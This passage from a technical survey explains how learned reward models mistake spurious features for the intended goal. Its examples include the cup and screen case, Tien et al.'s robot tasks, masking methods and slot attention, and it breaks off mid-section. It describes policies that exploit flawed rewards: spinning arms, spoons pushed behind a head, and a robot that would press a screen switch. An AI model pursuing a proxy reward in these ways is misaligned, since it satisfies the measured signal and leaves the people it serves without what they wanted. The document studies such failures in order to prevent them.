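# Object-centric and invariance-based representations as defenses against goal misidentification

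## How a learner infers the wrong goal, and why its input matters

In goal inference, a machine learning system works out what a person wants from their behaviour or judgments, because nobody has written the goal down as a formula. The system can mistake something that merely accompanied the goal in its data, such as a background colour or a position on a table, for the goal itself. Some remedies change the system's input or restrict what the inferred goal may depend on. Object-centric representations divide an image into separate objects, and invariance-based methods require an output to stay the same while some aspect of the input changes. How much these remedies can achieve depends on where the mistake comes from.

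The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A state describes the world at one moment; for a robot with a camera it is often just an image. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. A reward function gives each step a number, and the sum of these numbers is the trajectory's total reward. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions.

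In textbook reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where it is unclear how anyone would write one. A rough attempt often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies nobody, so human data has to replace the hand-written function.

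Demonstrations are one such source: trajectories that a person produced. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function under which the demonstrations come out as near-optimal. In the maximum-entropy version, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, the probability of a trajectory ζ grows exponentially with its reward:

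P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

Here f(ζ) lists the trajectory's features, θ gives each feature's weight in the reward, and Z(θ) sums the same exponential over all available trajectories so that the probabilities sum to one. The learner picks the θ that makes the demonstrations most probable. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to over 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns.

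Preferences are the other common source. A person watches two trajectories and picks the better one, which works even for behaviour that the person could recognise but never perform. Christiano and colleagues showed contractors pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and an answer took three to five seconds on average. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

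R(A) is the total reward that the reward model R assigns to trajectory A. The predicted probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another depends only on the gap between their rewards, much as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts who wins. A gap of 0 gives each trajectory a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 2 gives the higher-reward trajectory a probability of 0.881. Training adjusts R until its predicted probabilities match the choices people made.

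### The cup and the screen

Suppose a robot is meant to put a cup on a tray, in front of a screen that is sometimes blue and sometimes grey. Let x = 1 if the cup ends on the tray and z = 1 if the screen is blue, and let the reward model be R = w_x·x + w_z·z. The person judging the robot cares only about the cup, so the screen is a distractor, a part of the input with no bearing on the intended goal. By an accident of scheduling, the lab filmed every success in front of the blue screen and every failure in front of the grey one, so x = z in all the data. This correlation is spurious, meaning that it holds in the recordings but may vanish or reverse elsewhere.

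Every informative comparison in this data is between a trajectory with x = z = 1 and one with x = z = 0. The reward gap between them is w_x + w_z, which is the same for three quite different rewards.

| Weights (w_x, w_z) | What earns reward | P(better trajectory wins) in the data | P(x=1, z=0 beats x=0, z=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | the cup | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| (1, 1) | cup and screen equally | 0.881 | 0.5 |
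| (0, 2) | the screen | 0.881 | 0.119 |

Even a million more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish these rewards, because the fit depends on the weights only through their sum. A held-out test set from the same recordings would not reveal the problem either. The rewards differ only in the last column, which compares a success in front of the grey screen with a failure in front of the blue one, so the gap becomes w_x − w_z. There the third reward scores the failure above the success by the same margin as the first scores the success above the failure. A robot that optimized the third reward would have no reason to touch the cup, and if it could reach the switch for the screen, it would get more reward by pressing that.

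Demonstrations don't help the learner tell the three rewards apart either. If the only possible outcomes in the recording room are success in front of blue and failure in front of grey, Z(θ) has two terms, and the maximum-entropy formula gives each successful demonstration a probability of 0.881 under all three rewards. The result is worse if the learner assumes that the demonstrator could have chosen any of the four combinations of cup and screen, because a run of demonstrations that all end in front of blue then seems to show a preference for blue. Each one has probability 0.534 under the weights (1, 1) and only 0.440 under the correct weights (2, 0), so the reward that gives weight to the screen fits better.

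### What the data cannot settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state the problem in general form in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A process f turns a reward function into data. If the true reward is R*, the learner observes f(R*) and may infer any R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). This ambiguity is harmless if every such R′ gives the same result in the intended use, for instance the same optimal policy. All three rewards in the table pass that test as long as the robot stays in a room where the blue screen and the successful cup occur together, but they may fail it in another room.

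Skalse and colleagues prove that even infinitely many comparisons, with exact choice probabilities, do not determine the reward on any step that is unreachable in the training environment. They conclude that if the system encounters very different states in deployment, the learned reward there will depend mostly on inductive bias, the learner's built-in tendency to favor some solutions over others. Ziebart and colleagues had already called recovering the exact reward weights an ill-posed problem. They could accept this because a learner that matches the demonstrator's feature counts performs as well as the demonstrator whatever the true weights are, but that guarantee holds only in the environment of the demonstrations.

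Inductive bias is unreliable here. A preference for simple rewards does not distinguish between the weights (2, 0) and (0, 2), which are equally simple. The standard penalty on large squared weights would favor (1, 1). In a camera image, the screen also covers far more pixels than the cup, so it may well be the easier feature for a network to learn.

No amount of data can therefore favour the right reward if the goal and the distractor always occur together in it. The information needed to tell the goal from the distractor has to come from a designer who knows that the screen is irrelevant, from new data, or from a bias that happens to favour the right reward. New data helps only if it contains a distinguishing situation, one in which pursuing the intended goal and pursuing the proxy lead to different behaviour. If the person prefers the cup on the tray in front of grey, that single comparison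 raises the odds of (2, 0) against (0, 2) by a factor of 0.881/0.119, or about 7.4.

This optimism, like both formulas above, assumes that people tend to choose what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) challenge that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Without it, any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. Someone who puts a cup on a tray may be good at getting what they like, or perfectly bad at avoiding what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations does not rule out the second reading, because a reversed reward with a reversed planner is about as simple as the sensible pair. Watching the person in more environments may not help either. Changing the learner's input does not address this problem, because it affects only what the reward depends on and leaves the assumed model of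 the person unchanged.

### From brake lights to reward models

This concern developed in work on imitation learning that did not infer a reward. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's next action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy trained this way on camera images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the expert brakes. The policy learns to brake when the light is on, and it drives badly. The same network drives well if it is trained with the dashboard covered.

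In simulator results that de Haan and colleagues reproduce from earlier work, giving a driving policy access to the car's recent path made it better at predicting held-out expert actions but worse at driving. It needed more than twice as many interventions as a policy without that access (2.94 against 1.30) and had nearly twice as many collisions. The usual test, which measures prediction on held-out data, would have missed this. De Haan and colleagues propose collecting new evidence, either by asking the expert about states where candidate policies disagree or by running the candidates and comparing their returns. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a household example in which a robot infers a cup's position from a nearby bowl. It uses a linear-regression argument to show that relying on such a correlation does no harm until the correlation changes.

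A reward model learned from preferences can mistake a feature that merely accompanies the preferred behaviour for the goal itself. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports this problem in several simulated robot tasks. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) tests for it using background colour. In a pushing task, the preferred trajectories have a blue background and the others a grey one, while a second task reverses the colours. When the colours were swapped, standard Bradley–Terry reward models ranked only 23.3% and 11.3% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The models had learned to rely on the background, so they usually favoured the wrong trajectory after the swap.

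Another of their experiments shows how much the form of the input can matter. The robot has to handle the larger of two cubes, and in training the larger cube always has the same colour within a task. With a description of the simulator's state as input, reward models trained on single tasks still ranked between 54.0% and 98.7% of pairs correctly after a colour swap. With camera images, the range over the same four tasks was 5.3% to 61.0%. (Ziebart's taxi model could not have made such a mistake about, say, the colour of a billboard, because none of its 22 counts recorded billboards.)

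Hwang and colleagues also supplied the missing information by attaching a reason to each preference and training the model to explain the preference through that reason. Accuracy on the two background tasks rose to 79.3% and 90.0%. The simulator generated both the preferences and the reasons, so every reason referred to part of the true reward, which won't always be so for people's explanations. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence that the models lacked information rather than capacity.

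A similar problem occurs in language models. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) identifies response length and stylistic bias as features that can influence a learned reward without affecting the true one.

### Where the missing information can come from

The methods that change representations differ mainly in who or what supplies the deciding fact about the screen.

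- Masking deletes the screen from the input, on the word of a designer or of some procedure for finding irrelevant features.
- Object representations give cup, tray and screen separate descriptions, which builds in a bias towards rewards about things, though something must still pick out the things that count.
- Data augmentation recolours the screen in copies of the recordings and keeps the old labels, so the designer's claim that colour is irrelevant enters as extra data.
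- Domain randomization draws the screen's colour at random in newly generated scenes, which produces distinguishing situations, but somebody has to demonstrate or judge the task in them.
- Invariant risk minimization (IRM) takes recordings from several sources in which screen and cup go together to different degrees, and looks for a representation on which one and the same predictor is optimal in every source.

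IRM cannot help with the lab's current data, because x = z throughout the recordings, however they are divided into sources.

### Why a known reward is the easier case

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from research on a related problem, goal misgeneralization. Goal misidentification means inferring a reward that fits the human data but rewards the wrong thing when a policy optimizes it or the situation changes. In goal misgeneralization, the reward is correct throughout training, but the policy still ends up competently pursuing something else in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations, including a game-playing agent that ran past the coin it was supposed to collect. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to the same kind of tie as in the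 table. Two settings of a network's parameters do equally well in training but differ afterwards, and inductive bias and chance determine which one training finds.

The two problems differ in how they can be repaired. Suppose a simulator gives the robot the correct reward, (2, 0), but the tray always stands in front of a blue screen. The policy may learn to carry the cup to blue. If we then move the tray and keep training, the robot gets no reward for this mistake, so training corrects the policy. But suppose the robot trains on the misidentified reward, (0, 2), which rewards reaching blue. Further training with the tray moved then makes the robot better at carrying the cup to blue.

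Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, point out that situations that do not distinguish the true goal from a proxy never provide a training signal against pursuing the proxy. Their method is designed to find situations that do distinguish them, and it assumes that the reward signal in those situations is reliable. A learner doing goal inference can't rely on that signal, because the reward is what it is trying to infer.

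Work on representations for RL relies on the same assumption. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (Zhang, McAllister and colleagues, 2020) uses the reward to decide what in an image matters. It builds on bisimulation, which treats two states as equivalent if they yield the same immediate reward and, under every action, the same probabilities of moving to each group of equivalent states. The representation therefore leaves out clouds that don't affect present or future reward. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea with a compact state that has to predict rewards and the next compact state. It reports the highest mean return among the methods it compared on a benchmark with many visual distractors.

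Both methods must start with the right reward. Given the reward (0, 2), a perfect bisimulation would keep information about the screen and discard information about the cup, unless the cup affected the screen.

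## Removing or masking irrelevant features

The most direct defence against goal misidentification is to remove irrelevant features from the reward model's input. If a person knows that the screen behind the cup is irrelevant, they can remove it, and the learner then cannot represent any reward that depends on the screen. This requires no new recordings, only a correct judgment about which inputs are distractors. Results from simulated tasks, where the reward is known and researchers can remove exactly the right inputs, suggest that distractors are often only part of the problem, so removing them may not fully solve it.

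### What deleting the right inputs achieves

Tien and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of goal misidentification in learned rewards. They labeled preferences using the known true reward of simulated tasks, so the labels contained no errors. To get trajectories of varying quality, they ran an expert policy and replaced from none to all of its actions with random ones. Comparing every pair among 324 such trajectories gave 52,326 preferences. They fitted a small neural network to these preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps, and scored that policy with the true reward.

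In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward | What the policy did with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | folded its arm and spun |
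| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | moved the spoon towards and even behind the head |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | turned the end of its arm in circles near the itch |

The failures came from the learned reward rather than the policy training, since in all three tasks the reward scored the bad policy above the good one (45.0 against 3.4 in Reacher). More data of the same kind helped much in only one task. Increasing the number of preferences from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from zero to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. In a preliminary test, Tien and colleagues also collected preferences on the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds, but the problem remained.

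Reacher is the task where deleting irrelevant features works. Its reward model takes 13 numbers as input, but the true reward depends on only five: three for the gap between fingertip and target, and two for the joint torques. The other eight, which include the joint speeds, are distractors. In the training data, states with high reward had slightly higher joint speeds, so the model learned a small positive weight on speed. This does little harm at ordinary speeds, but a policy can spin the arm so much faster than anything in the data that the model rewards spinning more than reaching the target.

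Tien and colleagues removed the distractors a few at a time. Performance improved almost linearly with the number removed, while the reward model's test accuracy improved only slightly. A plausible reason for the performance gain is that each distractor is one more quantity that a policy can push far outside its usual range.

In the Feeding task, removing the distractors did not help, because the main error involved an input that the reward has to use. Let d be the spoon's position along a line from front to back through the patient's head, with the mouth at 0 and negative values in front of the face. Part of the true reward behaves like −|d|, falling as the spoon gets farther from the mouth. Nearly all the training trajectories stay in front of the face, where −|d| equals d. A network that rewards larger d therefore fits the data, but it keeps rewarding larger d after the spoon passes the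 mouth.

A mask can only keep the signed distance d or delete it. If it deletes d, the robot can't tell where the mouth is, and if it keeps d, both readings remain possible. It would help to add a trajectory that puts the spoon behind the head and is labeled as bad, or to replace d with the distance without its sign. Like masking, replacing d changes the representation, but it requires someone to know in advance which function of the input matters.

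Itch Scratching was harder still. The policy failed even when Tien and colleagues tried more preferences and a larger network, removed the distractors, and gave the model every input that the true reward uses. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, the point of contact has moved far enough since the last contact, and the force stays below a limit. None of these quantities is good or bad by itself, yet the learned reward gave each input roughly the same weight throughout a trajectory. Tien and colleagues suspect that the network relies on a few variables that correlate with reward most of the time and never learns the combination of conditions that makes a scratch count.

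Adding a "scratched" input, which indicates whether the robot has performed a valid scratch, sharply improved performance. But this input computes the hard part of the true reward, so anyone who can write it has already specified much of the goal by hand. By contrast, the true reward for HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is already one of the inputs. With the two larger datasets, the learned reward was roughly correct.

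Removing or masking irrelevant features can be enough to prevent goal misidentification when the goal is a simple function of the remaining features and the training data cover the situations the policy will reach.

### From an instruction to a mask

Tien and colleagues could delete the right inputs because they knew the true reward. The maker of a household robot does not, and one owner may care about the laptop while another cares about the table. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, take the judgment of relevance from the user's own words. (Minyoung Hwang, who led this work, is not the Minjune Hwang who led the work on attaching reasons to preferences.)

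In the task, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person. The reward model's input is a vector of 19 numbers rather than an image: three for the position of the robot's hand, nine for the hand's rotation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

1. A person demonstrates a trajectory and adds an instruction, such as "Stay away from the laptop".
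2. If the instruction is vague ("Stay away"), a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, the model can infer that the person meant the laptop.
3. A language model reads the clarified instruction and a description of the 19 numbers, and returns a mask m. The entry m_j is 1 if number j is relevant to the instruction and 0 if it isn't.
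4. During training, the program adds random noise between 0 and 1 to one irrelevant number at a time and penalizes the reward model for any change in its output.

The penalty and the full training objective are:

L_mask(θ) = E[ Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r_θ(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r_θ(s | ℓ)| ]

J(θ) = L_IRL(θ) + λ · L_mask(θ)

Here s is a state in the demonstration, s⁽ʲ⁾ is the same state with noise on number j, and ℓ is the instruction. The factor (1 − m_j) removes the penalty for relevant numbers. L_IRL measures how badly the reward r_θ explains the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model, and λ weights the penalty for depending on an irrelevant number. Hwang and colleagues used λ = 10 in simulation and λ = 1 on a real robot.

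For example, if the reward is linear and number j has weight w_j, noise of size ε changes the reward by |w_j|·ε. Since ε averages 0.5, each state adds λ·|w_j|/2 to the objective for every irrelevant number and nothing for the relevant ones. When the data determine only the sum of two weights, as with the cup and the screen, this penalty is enough to move all the weight onto the cup.

### Hard and soft masks

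A simpler design, called hard masking, multiplies the input by the mask, which sets every irrelevant number to zero. The penalty above is a soft mask, because it keeps all 19 numbers in the input and only penalizes the reward model for depending on the irrelevant ones.

Hwang and colleagues compared the two, using both masks from the language model and perfect masks derived from the true preference. Their baseline was a reward model that takes the instruction as input but has no mask. The simulated users had different preferences over five features: the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the orientation of the mug. Each feature could count in favour, count against or not matter, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where no feature matters. They tested whether the learned reward scored the better of two unseen trajectories higher.

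With perfect masks, both designs beat the baseline. With the language model's masks, hard masking did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. Hwang and colleagues think this is probably because hard masking sets inputs that matter to zero, and no amount of data can restore them. Soft masking still beat the baseline. To match it, the learner needed up to 33% more demonstrations with hard masks and up to 4.7 times as many with no mask.

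When instructions were clear, the language model never masked a relevant number (recall 1.000), but about a fifth of the numbers it kept were distractors (precision 0.789). For vague instructions, precision fell to 0.531 and recall to 0.910. Clarifying the vague instructions first raised precision to 0.705 but lowered recall slightly, to 0.882. The gain in precision is worth the loss in recall for a soft mask, but less clearly so for a hard mask, which completely removes any relevant number the language model misses.

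These scores probably overstate how well the method works. They come from six preferences with one relevant feature each, whereas instructions in the main comparison could involve up to five, which gives more chances to miss one. This may be why hard masks did badly there despite the perfect recall here. The clarification step was right 76.4% of the time on average, but Hwang and colleagues used the most accurate of five rounds for training. A robot in someone's home couldn't pick the most accurate round, because it would already have to know the right answer.

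The real-robot test used 1,200 demonstrations, which two experts gave by guiding the arm by hand. Hwang and colleagues measured regret, the gap in true reward between the best available trajectory and the one that the learned reward ranks first. Compared with the unmasked baseline, regret fell by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with the language model's masks. But the learned reward was only used to rank a fixed set of test trajectories. The Reacher policy failed by finding behaviour that nobody had recorded, which cannot happen with a fixed set. So the result shows that masks improve the ranking of ordinary trajectories, but not that the learned reward would remain reliable if a policy could search for high scores.

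### Stating a reason

Masking a named number is impossible when the input is an image. ReCouPLe, the method with which Hwang and colleagues attached a reason to each preference, makes the separation inside the network instead. An encoder turns a trajectory into a vector φ. A language model, which training leaves unchanged, turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the stated reason into a vector ψ. The trajectory's reward is φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that points along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

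φ∥ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ  and  φ⊥ = φ − φ∥

The reward splits the same way, into r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ. The first part expands to r∥ = (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ)/‖ψ‖², so for a given task and reason, r∥ depends on the trajectory only through φ·ψ, which measures how far the trajectory points in the direction of the reason.

Training makes r∥ alone predict the preference through the Bradley–Terry formula and discourages r⊥ from predicting it. The strict version of ReCouPLe penalizes the squared difference between r⊥ for the two trajectories, so that the part of the reward unrelated to the reason is similar for both. The penalty in Masked IRL has the same purpose but applies to a named number rather than a direction in a learned vector. The looser version only requires the two trajectories to differ more in r∥ than in r⊥. A further term limits r∥'s share of the total, so that the network does not attribute the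 whole reward to the reason.

Hwang and colleagues tested this on the tasks where the robot has to handle the larger of two cubes and the cubes' colours swap after training. With camera images and joint training on all four tasks, the strict version ranked 96.0% to 100% of pairs correctly after the swap, compared with 53.3% to 86.7% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with the same joint training.

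Most of the benefit seems to come from the constraint on r⊥. With images and only two tasks, accuracy on picking up the larger cube after the swap was 16.7% without reasons, 29.0% when the reason was only an extra training target, and 70.7% with the strict version of ReCouPLe. In the version that uses simulator states, removing the constraint cut average accuracy after the swap from 87.2% to 72.6%.

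The strict version works best when one reason explains every preference. When the reasons varied, as in the tasks with coloured backgrounds, the looser version did better, by 8 percentage points on pushing and 14 on pushing with a wall in the way.

People would not have to explain every choice. With simulator states, accuracy on picking after the swap was 78.3% when a quarter of the preferences had reasons, compared with 82.0% when all of them did. Accuracy rose to 86.7% with sixteen different wordings of the reason. But not every task showed a gain. With simulator states and four tasks, accuracy on pulling was 86.0%, about the same as for a Bradley–Terry model trained on pulling alone.

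The reason also contributes less on its own than these figures suggest. The language model processes only text, so the phrase "the cube is larger" gives the encoder no information about what a larger cube looks like. If there were only one task, in which the larger cube is always red, the encoder could represent redness along the direction of the reason and still satisfy every term of the training objective. A second task with the same reason and the opposite colours prevents this, because redness cannot then predict the preferences in both tasks.

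Every colour test of ReCouPLe contained such a reversal, including the one with blue and grey backgrounds. Joint training helped even without reasons. On the pulling task with images, it raised the ordinary model's score after the swap from 5.3% to 58.7%. The results therefore support using reasons to combine tasks whose spurious correlations conflict, but they provide little evidence on whether a reason could help a model learn the right goal from a single dataset in which the goal and the distractor always occur together.

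### When the mask is wrong

Masking a feature that matters can do more damage than failing to mask a distractor, which leaves the learner no worse off than before. In another experiment on Feeding, Tien and colleagues hid the state of the food from the reward model, although the preferences still depended on it. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same restricted view that trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the robot needed the hidden information to infer the goal but not to achieve it.

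Besides ignoring the food, the model put more weight on the position of the spoon relative to the mouth, and some weight on a joint angle and two components of the action that don't affect the true reward. Removing a relevant feature can thus make a reward model rely more on the remaining distractors.

Sometimes a robot can notice that something is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, study a person who pushes a robot arm to correct it. Suppose the robot's reward can depend only on the distance to the table, and the person pushes to keep a cup upright. The robot compares the actual push u with the smallest push u* that would have changed the table distance by the same amount:

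β̂ = k / (2c(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, and c sets how much the person is assumed to dislike effort. If the person pushed much harder than the change in table distance required, β̂ is low, which suggests that the push was about something else, so the robot barely updates its reward. In this example, a robot that trusted every correction equally learned a false preference about the table and oscillated unsteadily. The cautious robot avoided most of that, but it still learned nothing about keeping cups upright.

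Bobu and colleagues point out the limit of this check. The features already in the robot's model may happen to explain the person's behaviour fairly well, so the effect of the missing feature looks like slight noise. A spurious correlation can produce this result. If a mask removes the cup and keeps the screen, the screen explains every choice in the lab's recordings, and the check doesn't reveal the error.

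Soft masks have the same weakness. If the mask wrongly marks the cup as irrelevant, it penalizes weight on the cup but not on the screen. Both features fit the data equally well, so the learner moves all the weight to the screen. The learner can overcome this error only if the demonstrations contain evidence against the mask, and such demonstrations also make the mask less necessary.

The most likely source of a wrong mask may be that people leave things unsaid. Someone who tells a robot carrying coffee to "Stay away from the laptop" presumably also wants the mug kept upright. According to the Masked IRL paper, the correct mask for that instruction keeps only the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop. This mask marks the hand's rotation as irrelevant, so the training penalty teaches the reward model to give the same reward whether or not the mug tips over. Tests with simulated users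 could not reveal this problem, because any feature their instructions left out had no weight in their reward.

Demonstrations alone do not settle whether an unmentioned feature matters. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, explain why with a variant of the maximum-entropy model:

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σ_i β_i θ_i φ_i(τ) )

The weight θ_i is how much the person cares about feature i, and β_i is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. The data depend only on the product θ_iβ_i. If a person's distance from the laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, they may not care about the laptop, or they may have been busy keeping the cup level.

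To identify features it is unsure about, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who either pursued or ignored that feature. It then names the doubtful feature ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and requests new demonstrations with that feature in mind. In simulation, this recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random.

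When there were eight candidate features, Merker and colleagues had a language model filter them before the robot asked the user anything. The model was told to discard features that a typical person would not consider necessary, along with any whose effect was unclear. This spares the user questions about a fork or an apple, but if the filter drops a relevant feature, the robot will never ask about it. Merker and colleagues suggest that a later version could first ask the user whether a feature matters at all.

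Their study with 12 people and a real arm gives modest support. When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a normalized scale. It got worse by 0.018 after a plain request for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when participants had first watched the robot's current behaviour. But much of the difference came from how the learner weighted the new demonstrations. Without the special weighting, demonstrations given after the robot named the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences were not statistically significant. The robot also named the right feature every time, which it could not count on doing in practice.

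A system can also learn the mask from the demonstrations, without asking anyone. *TransMASK* (Parekh, Culbertson and Losey, 2026) does this for policies that imitate an expert without inferring a reward. Its network learns which parts of the state to suppress while it learns to predict the expert's actions. It can learn to suppress a distractor that changes while the expert's action stays the same. If a distractor always changes together with the goal, the demonstrations contain no such evidence, so the learned mask doesn't protect against it, even though this is the case where a designer's knowledge would be most useful.

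TransMASK also needs a state whose relevant and irrelevant parts are already separate, as does Masked IRL. A language model can find the three numbers that give the laptop's position in a vector of 19 labelled numbers. But in a camera image, the laptop covers different pixels whenever it or the camera moves, and its colour, size and position all affect the same pixels. A designer can cover a dashboard that never moves within the frame, but objects that do move must be found before anyone can say which of them matter. Parekh and colleagues suggest outlining each object with a separate vision model.

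## How slot-based models divide an image into objects

A program has to find a laptop's pixels before it can mask the laptop in a camera image. Slot-based models learn to find each object's pixels from images in which no one has outlined or named the objects. They turn an image into a small set of vectors called slots, each meant to describe one object. A reward model could then get information about the cup from one slot and about the screen from another.

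### Slot attention step by step

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that most of these models use.

1. A neural network turns the image into N feature vectors x_1 to x_N, one for each patch of the image.
2. The model draws K slots s_1 to s_K at random from a single Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it has learned.
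3. It divides each patch among the slots. The share of patch i that goes to slot j is a_ij:

M_ij = k(x_i)·q(s_j) / √D  and  a_ij = exp(M_ij) / Σ_l exp(M_il)

4. Each slot takes an average of the patches, weighted by its shares:

u_j = Σ_i a_ij v(x_i) / Σ_i a_ij

5. A small recurrent network, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), combines this average with the slot's old value, s_j ← GRU(s_j, u_j), and a second small network refines the result.
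6. The model repeats steps 3 to 5. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

Here k, q and v are learned linear maps into D dimensions. The sum in step 3 runs over slots, so each patch's shares add up to one and the slots compete for the patch. Ordinary attention would normalize over patches instead, so two slots could both concentrate on the cup while no slot covered the tray.

Suppose an image has three patches, each with a single number as its feature, positive for red and negative for blue. Two patches show a red cup (2 and 1) and one shows the blue screen (−2). The slots start at 0.3 and −0.1. To keep the arithmetic short, let k, q and v leave numbers unchanged, and let each slot become its new average. Slot 1's share of a patch x is then 1/(1 + exp(−x(s_1 − s_2))), which for the first patch is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) = 0.690.

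| Round | Slot 1's share of cup patch (2) | Slot 1's share of cup patch (1) | Slot 1's share of screen patch (−2) | New slot 1 | New slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.599 | 0.310 | 0.85 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 0.901 | 0.751 | 0.099 | 1.35 | −1.09 |
| 3 | 0.992 | 0.919 | 0.008 | 1.51 | −1.75 |

After three rounds, slot 1 is close to the average of the two cup patches and slot 2 is approaching the screen's value. The small difference between the starting values decided which slot got the cup, so swapping them would put the cup in slot 2. One weakness of the example is that if the second cup patch were a blue handle with value −1, most of it would go to the screen's slot in every round.

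The model is trained to reconstruct the image. A decoder turns each slot separately into a full-size picture and a mask. It normalizes the masks so they sum to one at every pixel, then adds up the pictures weighted by their masks. Training reduces the squared difference between this sum and the original image. Because a slot can hold only limited information and is decoded separately, the model does best if each slot covers a part of the image that is easy to describe by itself, which in simple scenes turns out to be an object.

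Locatello and colleagues scored the masks with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how well two groupings of pixels agree, where 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match. On rendered scenes with up to six geometric shapes, slot attention scored 98.8%, while a plain network used instead scored 60.4%. Slot attention still scored 98.5% on greyscale versions of these scenes, so it didn't need colour to divide them. On white shapes against a black background, where only the outlines distinguish the objects, it scored 69.4%.

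### From pixels to pretrained features

Slot attention trained on pixels fails on more realistic images. *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning* (2022) suggests that pixel reconstruction rewards getting the colours right first, which lowers the error quickly without requiring the model to find objects. It introduced DINOSAUR, which keeps slot attention but changes what the decoder has to reproduce:

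L = ‖y − h‖²

Here y is the decoder's output, and h contains the features that a pretrained vision network, usually DINO, computes for each patch. DINO learned from a large collection of unlabelled photographs. Its features are fairly uniform within an object even when the object's colours vary, so the blue handle is more likely to end up in the same slot as the rest of the cup.

On MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes with three to ten scanned objects on detailed backgrounds, slot attention trained on pixels had an ARI of 43.8%, the same score as dividing every image into regular blocks. DINOSAUR reached 68.6%. *When Slots Compete* (Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues, 2026) compiles results on COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday scenes. It reports mean best overlap, which finds the predicted mask that best fits each real object, divides their shared area by their combined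 area, and averages the results. Pixel-based slot attention scored 17.2%, DINOSAUR 32.3%, and a later model called SPOT 35.0%. That is a big improvement, but an average overlap of about a third is still far from separating each object accurately.

DINOSAUR's gain comes mainly from reconstructing DINO features instead of pixels. The model produced striped masks when it had a pretrained DINO encoder but still reconstructed pixels. With an encoder trained from scratch to reproduce DINO's features, it did about as well on COCO as with the pretrained encoder (ARI 40.9% against 40.5%).

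Even with pretrained features, the choice of decoder affects what the model treats as one object. With a Transformer decoder, which reconstructs the patches one after another, DINOSAUR tends to put objects of the same kind into one slot. A simpler decoder that handles each slot separately is better at keeping them in different slots. The choice would matter for a robot that has to learn which of two mugs its owner prefers.

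### What slots offer a reward model

Suppose the cup, the tray and the screen each have their own slot, and the reward model gives slot k a gate g_k that is either 0 or 1:

R = Σ_k g_k · r(s_k)

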